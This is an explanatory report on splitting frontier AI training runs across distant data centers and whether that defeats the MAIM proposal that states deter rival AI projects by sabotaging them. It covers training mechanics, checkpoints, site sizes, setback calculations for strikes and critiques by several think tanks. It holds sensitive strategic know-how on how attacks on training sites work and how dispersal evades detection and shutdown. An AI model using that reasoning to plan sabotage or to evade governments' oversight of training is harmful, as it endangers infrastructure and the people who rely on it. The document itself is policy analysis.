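# Splitting AI training across sites as protection against strikes on data centers

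## How a frontier model is trained and what a strike would destroy

Multi-site training uses several physically separate data centers to train one AI model. Developers have looked at it mainly as a way around electricity shortages, since few places can supply a campus that draws as much power as a large city. It also affects security. The most capable models, called frontier models, are trained in continuous computations, or training runs, that last weeks or months and occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Those chips usually stand on one campus, which gives a rival state that wants to stop the project a single target. If the run could continue at several distant sites, or resume elsewhere after an attack, one strike would achieve less. Some hold that a strike can stop a project outright, some that dispersal defeats the threat, and some that it helps only in part. The disagreement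 is largely about how training works and which parts of it a strike can destroy.

### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with near-random weights and adjusts them little by little until the model predicts its training text well. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

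Each adjustment is one training step. The chips run a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model and measure how far its predictions miss. They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. A program called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights, and the next step starts from the new weights. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, considers a hypothetical run far larger than any so far. With batches of about 1.1 billion tokens, the run would need about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

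Each training step needs the result of the one before, so adding chips helps only if they divide the work within a step. Past a certain batch size, larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns, so a developer can't keep reducing the number of steps by processing more text in each one.

Engineers can divide a training step by placing different layers of the model on different chips (pipeline parallelism) or by splitting the large multiplications inside a layer across chips (tensor parallelism). Chips that share one copy of the model in these ways must pass intermediate results back and forth many times per step. Engineers can also give several groups of chips a full copy of the model each and a different part of the batch (data parallelism). These groups need to exchange data only once per step to keep their copies from drifting apart, but they must exchange the whole gradient, which has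 one entry for every weight. In synchronous training, all groups combine their gradients before any of them goes on, so one group that fails or falls behind holds up all the others.

### Links inside a rack, across a campus and between cities

How far apart two chips can be depends on how often they must exchange data and how much. As far as they can, engineers keep the parts of the job that exchange the most data inside a single rack, a cabinet of servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs through short connections that are much faster than any connection leaving the rack. For traffic to other racks, each GPU has a port that carries 400 gigabits per second, or 28.8 terabits per second for the whole rack.

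Switches and optical fiber connect the racks across a campus, over distances of up to a few kilometers. Epoch AI calculates that a 300-megawatt site would hold about 1,530 of these racks, and the links leaving them would have a combined capacity of about 44,000 terabits per second. Links between cities carry far less. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second in total, less than 0.5% of the racks' combined capacity.

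Distance also adds delay. A signal in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 5 milliseconds over 1,000 kilometers. That delay is negligible when sites exchange gradients once every few seconds, but it would make training impractically slow if distant chips shared one copy of the model and had to trade results throughout each step. Plans for distant sites therefore normally give each site at least one full copy.

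The remaining problem is the size of the gradient. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient is 810 gigabytes, and an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take almost eleven minutes to send it once. A single rack's outside ports could send it in about a quarter of a second. Companies that want to train across cities therefore use dedicated fiber.

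### Which work splits easily

The training described so far is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with further pretraining followed by large-scale RL.

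In reinforcement learning (RL), generating the model's attempts takes up much of the computation and is far easier to split across sites than pretraining. A rack that generates attempts needs only an occasional copy of recent weights, and it returns text and scores, which are tiny compared with a gradient. Racks 1,000 kilometers apart needn't finish at the same time. Only the chips that use the scored attempts to update the weights still have to work as one tightly connected group. Generating synthetic data, in which existing models write text or problems to train a later model, is even easier to split because the racks need nothing from each other. For this reason, Epoch AI treats a run of pure pretraining as the worst case for dispersal, and it expects much of the computing power in a very large cluster to go to synthetic data and RL attempts.

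It is hard to establish how frontier developers now divide training between pretraining and RL, because none appears to have published the split. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, judged that the laboratories still spent little on RL compared with pretraining. By January 2026 it described them as intent on scaling up RL, and pointed out that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. The following month, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) gave firmer evidence, reporting that training after pretraining had used more computing power than pretraining the underlying model, though the ratio for this specialized coding model may not carry over to a general one. In August 2026 OpenAI referred to its "largest planned frontier RL run", so RL there now has very large runs of its own. It seems clear enough that RL's role is growing,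 which favors splitting training across sites.

The final run also accounts for a minority of what a developer spends on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies and found that final runs took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Final runs keep their chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual calculation is probably higher. Epoch AI has also estimated, more roughly, that AI's power demand divides about equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users), which gives training a larger share than the spending figures do.

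A developer that loses a training run probably has other chips it could reassign. It has also already paid for most of the exploration and knows which training recipe works, so a second attempt should cost much less than the whole project did.

### The largest sites and the length of runs

Most public knowledge of the sites themselves comes from Epoch AI, which estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. These were the five largest by power in its count of late 2026:

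| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing (MW) | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

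For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Newer chips count for several each, so sites with new Nvidia hardware have fewer physical chips than H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists clusters at the Colossus 2 site totaling at least 440,000 Nvidia processors by June 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives Abilene 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips in November. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's less powerful Trainium2, already had nearly 500,000 chips running in October 2025, when the site had well under half its present power.

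The estimates are rough, with power figures falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. They also go out of date quickly, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Several companies can share a site, and a single training run may use only part of one. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run to that point, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At Colossus 2, 110,000 chips of the same generation take about 210 megawatts. If Astra's chips drew power at the same rate, the run needed roughly 200 megawatts, about a quarter of what the Abilene site can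 now supply. Two years earlier, Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts.

Planners worry about the concentration of single projects, because the industry as a whole is already dispersed. The largest site holds about 8 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts that Epoch AI counts across 99 data centers. Even a single company's chips may be far apart. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Amazon had spread a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of those chips served users, however, and their spread doesn't mean that a training run was split across the three states.

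Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, and Epoch AI reports that many runs now exceed 100. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. The trend would reach that limit around 2027. Durations for the newest models are hard to find, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few months for a current run.

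### Three losses and one delay

A strike on a training site can cost the developer three different things.

A strike that destroys the chips would also erase recent training progress, because the current weights are held in the chips' memory. To guard against ordinary breakdowns, developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state that consists of the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data. After a strike, the developer can resume from the latest surviving checkpoint but must repeat all the computation done since. A checkpoint stored in the same building may also be destroyed, so the developer can only count on the latest copy stored elsewhere.

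A strike would also destroy computing capacity. If the software can continue with fewer chips, how fast training can continue depends on the surviving share, the fraction of the run's capacity that still works. The financial loss could be large. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 data center had a capital cost of $35.8 billion when it had 946 megawatts of power capacity.

The last is the time it takes to replace that capacity, which varies widely. A company with a second large cluster might move the run there within days, displacing the cluster's other work. A company without one has to build a replacement. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle took one year and ten months to go from early foundations to operation, in peacetime.

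The setback is the calendar delay that a strike adds to a training run. It includes the time spent repeating lost work and the extra time the remaining work takes while capacity is missing or reduced. Suppose a strike destroys the only site of a 100-day run on day 60. If a day-old checkpoint survives elsewhere and an equal cluster comes free after two weeks, the setback is about 15 days. With the same wait but no surviving checkpoint, it is 74 days. If the developer has to wait 22 months for a new site, the setback approaches two years, and the checkpoint hardly matters. By then, the old run may not be worth resuming, since a fresh run with newer methods could well overtake it.

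These losses depend on the kind of attack. A cyberattack might corrupt the weights or delete checkpoints and leave every chip intact. A saboteur inside the site could damage either the model files or the chips. Cutting the power supply or the fiber idles the chips until repairs are finished. Missiles and drones can destroy the chips, the buildings and the local checkpoints together. All of these attacks figure in the debate over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Distance between sites protects mainly against physical attack, and much less against malicious code, which can reach every site that runs the same software. The main test of dispersal is therefore the physical loss of a site, its chips or its connections.

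## The case that a strike can stop a frontier AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the best-known case that a rival could stop a frontier project, and gave MAIM its name. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time. The paper came out in March 2025, a few months after a US congressional commission suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human experts at almost every intellectual task. The paper's main objection to such a project was that China would sabotage it before it could succeed.

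### Why a state would threaten sabotage

A government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has reason to step in whether or not the rival can control the system. If the rival keeps control, it could gain weapons that no other country can counter. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of missile defenses good enough to blunt a nuclear counterattack and AI that helps locate submarines. If the rival loses control, every other country is in danger too. Countries that can't win the race may have the most reason to step in, and Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that Russia would react much as China would.

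Advocates of deterrence most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and build their own successors. Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 human researchers that suddenly has 100,000 AI researchers, all working much faster than people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a rival would still have time to respond, because most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence.

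If leaders expect rivals to disable a project before it is finished, they have less reason to start it. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. But MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a state practicing MAIM would act first by disabling the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

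### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues ordered the possible actions by severity, so that a state could show its alarm with milder steps before using force.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
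| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, opened its report on the proposal with the idea of foreign nations blowing up data centers. But Hendrycks and colleagues called physical attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expected hackers and insiders to do most of the sabotage. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a developer might mistake slow sabotage for bad luck. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an attacker who wanted to go further could disable the nearby power plant.

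Hendrycks and colleagues also seek to limit escalation by advising that large data centers be built far from major cities, as nuclear powers do with missile silos, so that an attack wouldn't put cities "into the crossfire". Remoteness helps with electricity as well, since cutting power from a plant that also serves a city would hurt its residents. This advice does nothing to protect the project, and it could make the threat more believable, because an attacker that risks fewer civilian deaths has less reason to hesitate.

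They also want states to deliberately leave the projects vulnerable. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, and they propose similar understandings against fortifying data centers. They say they are not calling for attacks but describing a standoff they expect to arise anyway.

### What the argument assumes about data centers

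The physical part of the threat works only if an attacker can find the project, reach it and do damage that takes a long time to repair.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that most AI compute (computing power) "is heavily concentrated in large datacenters." They were discussing how to keep chips away from terrorists, and their passage on sabotage more or less assumes the same concentration. The claim holds for individual training runs, such as that of GPT-6 Astra, but it is less accurate for the industry as a whole, which is already dispersed.

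They described the desert compound of an American Manhattan Project as "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Hendrycks added in the interview that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. The biggest sites do seem easy to observe by satellite, since Epoch AI can estimate their power even without a government's spy satellites. It is much less clear whether a satellite can show which site is training which model.

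Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "above-ground datacenters cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles". They didn't estimate how long rebuilding one would take, but Epoch AI's figure of 22 months for the first buildings at New Carlisle gives a rough idea. They also argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A developer that lost its chips might then be unable to buy more.

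Hendrycks and colleagues argued that building data centers underground to protect them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also argued that cooling would be difficult and that the site would be hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and insiders could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the project during construction. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja repeated the point about size and heat. They added that protective measures take effort away from the race, and that a state that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate gives its rivals evidence of hostile intent.

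Those replies concern hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja never mention splitting a training run across distant sites. That objection is harder to answer, because several modest data centers don't have the cooling and construction problems of one enormous bunker. The closest thing to a concession is a remark by Hendrycks and colleagues that AI-assisted inspections could help in a far future "when AI development requires less centralization".

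*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, does address the objection. Delaney has criticized MAIM, but in this paper he collects the strongest arguments on both sides. One reason he lists why the United States might not give in to sabotage is that AI development could continue through distributed training, another name for multi-site training. On behalf of MAIM's defenders, he answers that compute is "currently very centralized" and that decentralizing it would take time and money while China caught up. He adds that an attacker could plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own model with military work.

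The first two answers depend on conditions that are changing. Electricity is scarce, which gives developers a separate reason to spread training out, and a company that links distant campuses for power has already paid much of the cost of dispersal. The answer about malicious code is stronger because it would apply no matter how many sites the developer used.

### How much delay is enough

The argument doesn't require a strike to end a project for good. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for a stalemate that would postpone superintelligence but not last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold "for some years", until states can move to something they can verify. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months.

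Critics of MAIM have argued that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI development. If they are right, a six-month delay could erase most or all of the leader's advantage, while a two-week delay would barely reduce it.

Delaney is far from certain that even the six-month standard would be met. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would cause a delay of that length and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, and he treats them as largely independent, but they show how much of the argument depends on political will. If the infrastructure assumptions are wrong, the last two probabilities would be lower.

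MAIM's defenders have also weakened some of their claims for it. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume its rivals will disable the project before it nears completion. By September, answering critiques such as Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept racing, because threats would push it toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. They also played down the comparison with MAD, writing that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". But they went further than before in arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. Their account of the data centers changed little.

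Physical attacks on data centers became less hypothetical in 2026. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, relayed a report that Iran had threatened American AI data centers. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. But Iran was attacking cloud facilities in wartime, which is weak evidence that a state would strike a training site in peacetime to keep a rival from finishing a model.

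### The argument with ten sites instead of one

Suppose a developer spreads a 100-day training run evenly over ten sites, and after a strike the run continues on the surviving sites at a speed proportional to their number. If *L* days of work at full speed remain when the strike comes and a share *s* of the sites survives, finishing takes *L*/*s* days and the setback is *L*/*s* − *L* days. The figures below leave out lost progress, replacement chips and any slowdown from splitting the run across sites.

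| Sites destroyed | Setback if the strike comes at the start | Setback if it comes on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 days | 4 days |
| 5 | 100 days | 40 days |
| 7 | 233 days | 93 days |
| 8 | 400 days | 160 days |
| 9 | 900 days | 360 days |

Losing one site delays the run by days. To delay it by six months, an attacker would have to destroy seven sites at the start, or nine on day 60. Replacement chips would make the longest delays much shorter than the figures shown. But the calculation also assumes, in the developer's favor, that the run adapts at once. If the software stops whenever a site drops out, one strike still halts the whole run until engineers restart it on the other nine sites.

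A strike on a single-site run doesn't guarantee a six-month delay either. If the developer has a checkpoint stored elsewhere and can soon get an equal cluster, it might lose only a couple of weeks. Each of the five largest sites now has more than three times the power that Astra's training seems to have needed. Those sites serve different companies, and some use different chips, so moving the run would be slow and would displace other work. But a government that badly wanted the model might order the move anyway. So even today, an attacker may need to destroy or disable the likely substitutes as well as the training site.

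A major power may be able to hit seven or nine undefended sites, but doing so would be a serious escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large attack on many data centers on the last step of their escalation ladder, together with threats against targets unrelated to AI. If a project has one remote site, an attacker could hope to stop it with a single strike and keep the conflict small. To attack ten sites, it would have to accept something much closer to war, and the developer's government has more reason to think the threat is a bluff. This seems to be the most serious way that dispersal weakens MAIM.

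Its defenders could correctly reply that they never relied on missiles. Malicious code can spread to all ten sites, and a corrupt insider with access to the training data can spoil the run wherever the chips are. A blockade of chip supplies works regardless of the number of sites, though it would limit replacement and growth and wouldn't stop a run already under way. Dispersal doesn't weaken the motive for sabotage either. But Hendrycks and colleagues put physical attacks on the escalation ladder for the case in which quieter methods fail. If dispersal makes those attacks too costly or too weak, a developer that also secures its software has much less to fear.

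Dispersal would also make the project harder to find. A run of Astra's apparent size, split ten ways, would need about 20 megawatts per site, less than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An attacker might not be able to tell such a site from an ordinary data center in satellite images, and so would depend on spies to learn which sites belonged to the project. Splitting a run of several gigawatts would still leave sites large enough for anyone to see.

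Hendrycks and Khoja could extend their argument about hostile intent from hardened sites to dispersed ones, but it would be less convincing. Hardly anyone would bury a large data center except to protect it, but a company might link ten campuses because no single place can supply enough electricity. A rival would have trouble telling that apart from preparation to withstand an attack, and it couldn't treat every new fiber link as a provocation.

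The recursion would depend even less on a single site than a training run does. The 100,000 AI researchers in Hendrycks's example would be copies of a finished model, and copies can work in different cities because they exchange little beyond text and code. They would also need chips for experiments, but developers can run many separate experiments at different sites. Only the large training runs for each new model would still need tightly connected chips. Destroying one site in ten might leave about nine-tenths of the researchers still working.

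## The case that dispersal defeats the threat of a strike

If a training run can lose any one of its sites and carry on, an attacker has to choose between a small strike that achieves little and a large one that comes close to open war. A rival that understands this has little reason to threaten a strike, and the developer has little reason to fear one. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, discouraging an action by making it unlikely to succeed. MAIM uses denial to deter a rival's AI project by threatening to make it fail, and dispersal uses denial to deter the strike.

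MAIM's best-known critics mention dispersal only briefly and rely mostly on other objections.

### What MAIM's critics say about dispersal

Wildeford and Delaney's joint critique comes closest to arguing that dispersal defeats the threat of a strike. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find each one missing or doubtful in MAIM. Dispersal affects two of them, clear warning of an attack and near certainty that retaliation would succeed. They write that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training run to another one. They add that distributed computing is making AI projects less dependent on particular buildings and might let a project grow in relative secrecy. They give these ideas only a few sentences and don't estimate how long a move would take.

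Most of their case is political. AI advances in small steps, so there is no obvious moment to attack, and an attack could bring a devastating response. They note that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. These objections apply as much to an attack on a single campus as to an attack on ten sites.

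The most systematic critique is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI does not object in principle to stopping AI projects by force. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international moratorium that countries would enforce with airstrikes on data centers if necessary. *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions that a threat must meet to deter a rival, and dispersal makes four of them harder to meet.

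| Condition for deterrence | Effect of dispersal |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | None |
| The attacker can see whether the rival has crossed it | Harder, because small sites attract less notice |
| The attacker can explain clearly where the line is | None |
| The attacker is able to carry out the threat | Harder, because there are more sites to destroy |
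| The attacker is willing to carry it out | Less likely, because a larger attack is closer to war |
| The threatened cost outweighs what the rival hopes to gain | Harder, because losing a site means delay and not failure |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits at all | None |

MIRI discusses dispersed hardware only in relation to the attacker's ability to carry out the threat, and the other effects in the table extend its reasoning. It argues that neither missiles nor malicious code would reach enough of the chips. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to cover because they come in different types and belong to different organizations. This variety is more typical of the industry than of a single training run, whose sites would usually run one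 developer's software. The essay also reports that its author has never seen sabotage halt AI development in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that delay is too weak a threat to deter a state that hopes for world dominance. Its main objection, however, is that the red lines are too vague and too hard to monitor. It would prefer earlier ones, based on the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. If developers could train frontier models without such concentration, that would also weaken MIRI's proposed data center red line.

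Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which RAND published in the same month that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the idea. Mazarr later restated their main point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland. But that count covers a whole national industry. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at one site in Texas, and an attacker who knew that could have ignored nearly all the others. The larger count matters if the attacker can't tell which sites are training the model, or also wants to destroy the places where the developer could restart.

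The RAND response also argued that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI program as by having it sabotaged, so even a believable threat might not persuade it to stop. It warned that two countries watching each other for ambiguous signs of progress could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) describes four difficulties in monitoring a rival's AI project. Chips and data centers are poor guides to how advanced a project is, progress may come too quickly for spies to follow, development takes place at many laboratories and worksites, and spying can itself raise tensions. The third difficulty concerns dispersal, but as an obstacle to watching a project, not as protection against an attack. Arnold also doesn't claim that poor visibility prevents strikes. A country might see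 its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

An anonymous defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford's post, conceded that "hardening and dispersing compute as much as possible" was among the attractive ways to undermine it. The commenter suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power centralized for the sake of stability. Companies that are spreading out to find electricity would have to give up capacity under such an agreement.

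### Distributed and decentralized training

The critics use "distributed" and "decentralized" loosely, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish the two in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one organization runs the training across multiple sites. The paper's examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though the distances between the data centers are not public. In decentralized training, many participants contribute chips without central coordination. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents over ordinary internet connections.

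In their abstract, Kryś and colleagues link both kinds to a loss of governments' ability to detect a run or shut it down. The detection argument does apply to both. A developer could divide a run into smaller jobs and place them with several cloud companies, so that no single job looks large enough to worry a regulator. Low-communication training makes this easier because the sites seldom exchange data. INTELLECT-1's contributors merged results only every 38 minutes. Cloud companies might still recognize the pattern from the volume of traffic and the addresses at each end, but they would have to share that information with one another. A foreign intelligence service would find it harder to get.

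Kryś and colleagues' argument about shutdown is almost entirely about decentralized training. In a fully decentralized network, chips coordinate directly with one another, newcomers join without anyone's approval, and the remaining participants reorganize when one disappears. That would leave nobody for a government to order to stop and no building worth bombing. The volunteer protein-research project Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, though Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of computation.

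When Kryś and colleagues wrote, no training network had become fully decentralized, and they expected the large cloud companies to keep leading. The startups had pretrained models of around 10 billion weights, about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and these performed worse than ordinary models of similar size. The training that is hardest to destroy is therefore far from the frontier. A frontier developer that uses several sites still has managers whom its own government can order to stop and a limited number of large buildings that a foreign government can attack.

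### Where the argument is weak

Applied to a frontier developer with several large sites, the case for dispersal has five steps:

1. A run that loses one site continues on the others.
2. The remaining sites can finish it soon enough to matter.
3. An attacker must therefore destroy most of the sites before the run ends.
4. An attack of that size needs more weapons and better intelligence, and the victim will treat it as war.
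5. Rivals therefore don't attempt it, and nobody believes a threat to do so.

The first step assumes that sites fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of destroying each of ten sites. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on one control system, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of disabling it, the chance of losing the whole run is at least 10 percent. Adding more sites doesn't lower that figure. The training method can also link the sites' failures, since ordinary synchronous training stops whenever a site drops out. Newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo are designed to remove that weakness.

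A single attack may also disable several sites in the same region. On the morning of March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Gulf and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Although Amazon had several sites in the area, banks, businesses and consumers suffered serious disruption. The attack shows that a few data centers in one region offer limited safety, but it doesn't show that China could do the same in Texas and Ohio, because the Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iran. Days later, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urged governments to prioritize geographic dispersion. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects the largest new campuses to become high-value targets.

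Whether the remaining capacity is enough depends on how evenly the developer has divided the run. Losing one of ten equal sites delays the run by days. But companies build where they can get power and land, and tend to put as many chips as they can in each place. Suppose one campus holds 60 percent of a run's chips and four smaller sites hold 10 percent each. If a strike destroys the large campus alone when the run has 60 days left, the small sites need 150 days to finish, a setback of 90 days.

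It is also doubtful that using many sites would force an attacker to launch a single huge attack, because the attacker needn't hit them all at once. In the earlier example of a 100-day run on ten equal sites, suppose the attacker destroys one site at regular intervals, starting one interval into the run. Assume also that the run adapts immediately and the developer never replaces a lost site.

| Time between strikes | Sites destroyed | Result |
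|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | The run finishes on day 117 |
| 20 days | 7 | The run finishes on day 147 |
| 10 days | 10 | The run ends on day 100 with 55 percent of the work done |

The run needs 1,000 site-days of work (ten sites for 100 days). If a strike destroys one site every *T* days, the sites can complete at most *T* × (10 + 9 + … + 1), or 55*T*, site-days before the last one is gone. The run therefore cannot finish if strikes come more often than about every 18 days. An attacker with few weapons, or one that wants to raise the pressure gradually, could do a lot of damage this way.

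A slow campaign also has disadvantages for the attacker. Between strikes, the developer can move work to other clusters, and its government can set up air defenses or retaliate. If the developer can add an equal site as often as the attacker destroys one, the training run loses little. There is some evidence that attackers do return, at least in wartime. The newsletter Memorandum described reports of another strike on an Amazon facility in Bahrain around April 1, a month after the first attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the rivalry between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would give them the highest economic growth, and repeated rounds make the rivalry less stable. The model doesn't represent individual data centers, but it gives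 little support to the idea that an attacker would stop after one failed strike.

Even if dispersal makes a limited strike useless, the attacker may not back down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are optimistic, and in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* they propose that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient, with the Cold War as their model. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller recalled that the superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack in the 1950s, but that by the late 1960s enough of their weapons could survive such an attack to give leaders more options in a crisis and less reason to hurry.

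The comparison with missiles is imperfect, because a missile that survives an attack preserves the existing balance by letting a country retaliate, while a training run that survives lets a country keep moving toward the superintelligence its rival fears. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In that case, dispersal would have ruled out limited strikes and left only the worst options.

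Mazarr thinks this danger is overstated because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small advances, with no single moment at which a rival must act or lose everything. Leaders who share that expectation can tolerate a project they can't destroy. But if leaders expect a sudden jump, a project spread across ten sites they can't reach may frighten them more than one at a single site within reach.

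## The case that dispersal helps only in part

On a third view, developers can split a frontier training run but are unlikely to split it very far. Companies prefer large campuses and link distant ones when they run short of electricity. A dispersed run would therefore probably occupy a few enormous sites that anyone with satellite images could find. A strike on one site would slow the run without ending it, and the attacker would probably know where to strike next. Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on energy supply and AI regulation, not on military strikes.

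### Why developers build campuses first

Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 data centers in the eastern United States. The sites would be beside gas power plants with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect them. Epoch AI calculated that the network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs and at most five days to a 100-day run. It still expects companies to choose such a layout only when they have no other option.

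Some of the reasons given are practical. Every long-distance link is one more thing that can break, and engineers have to coordinate checkpoints, scheduling and the exchange of gradients between sites. Each site also needs its own permits, skilled workers and materials, and a fiber route that crosses state lines needs permits along the way.

Epoch AI also argues that a campus leaves the developer freer to change its training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but methods that need heavy communication work only on a campus. The growth of reinforcement learning and synthetic data currently favors dispersal, but a new technique could reverse that. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on buildings has good reason to prefer a campus, since it can't be sure which methods it will need. That preference could also make recovery from a strike harder,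 because a developer that has designed its training around one campus can't simply resume it on scattered smaller clusters.

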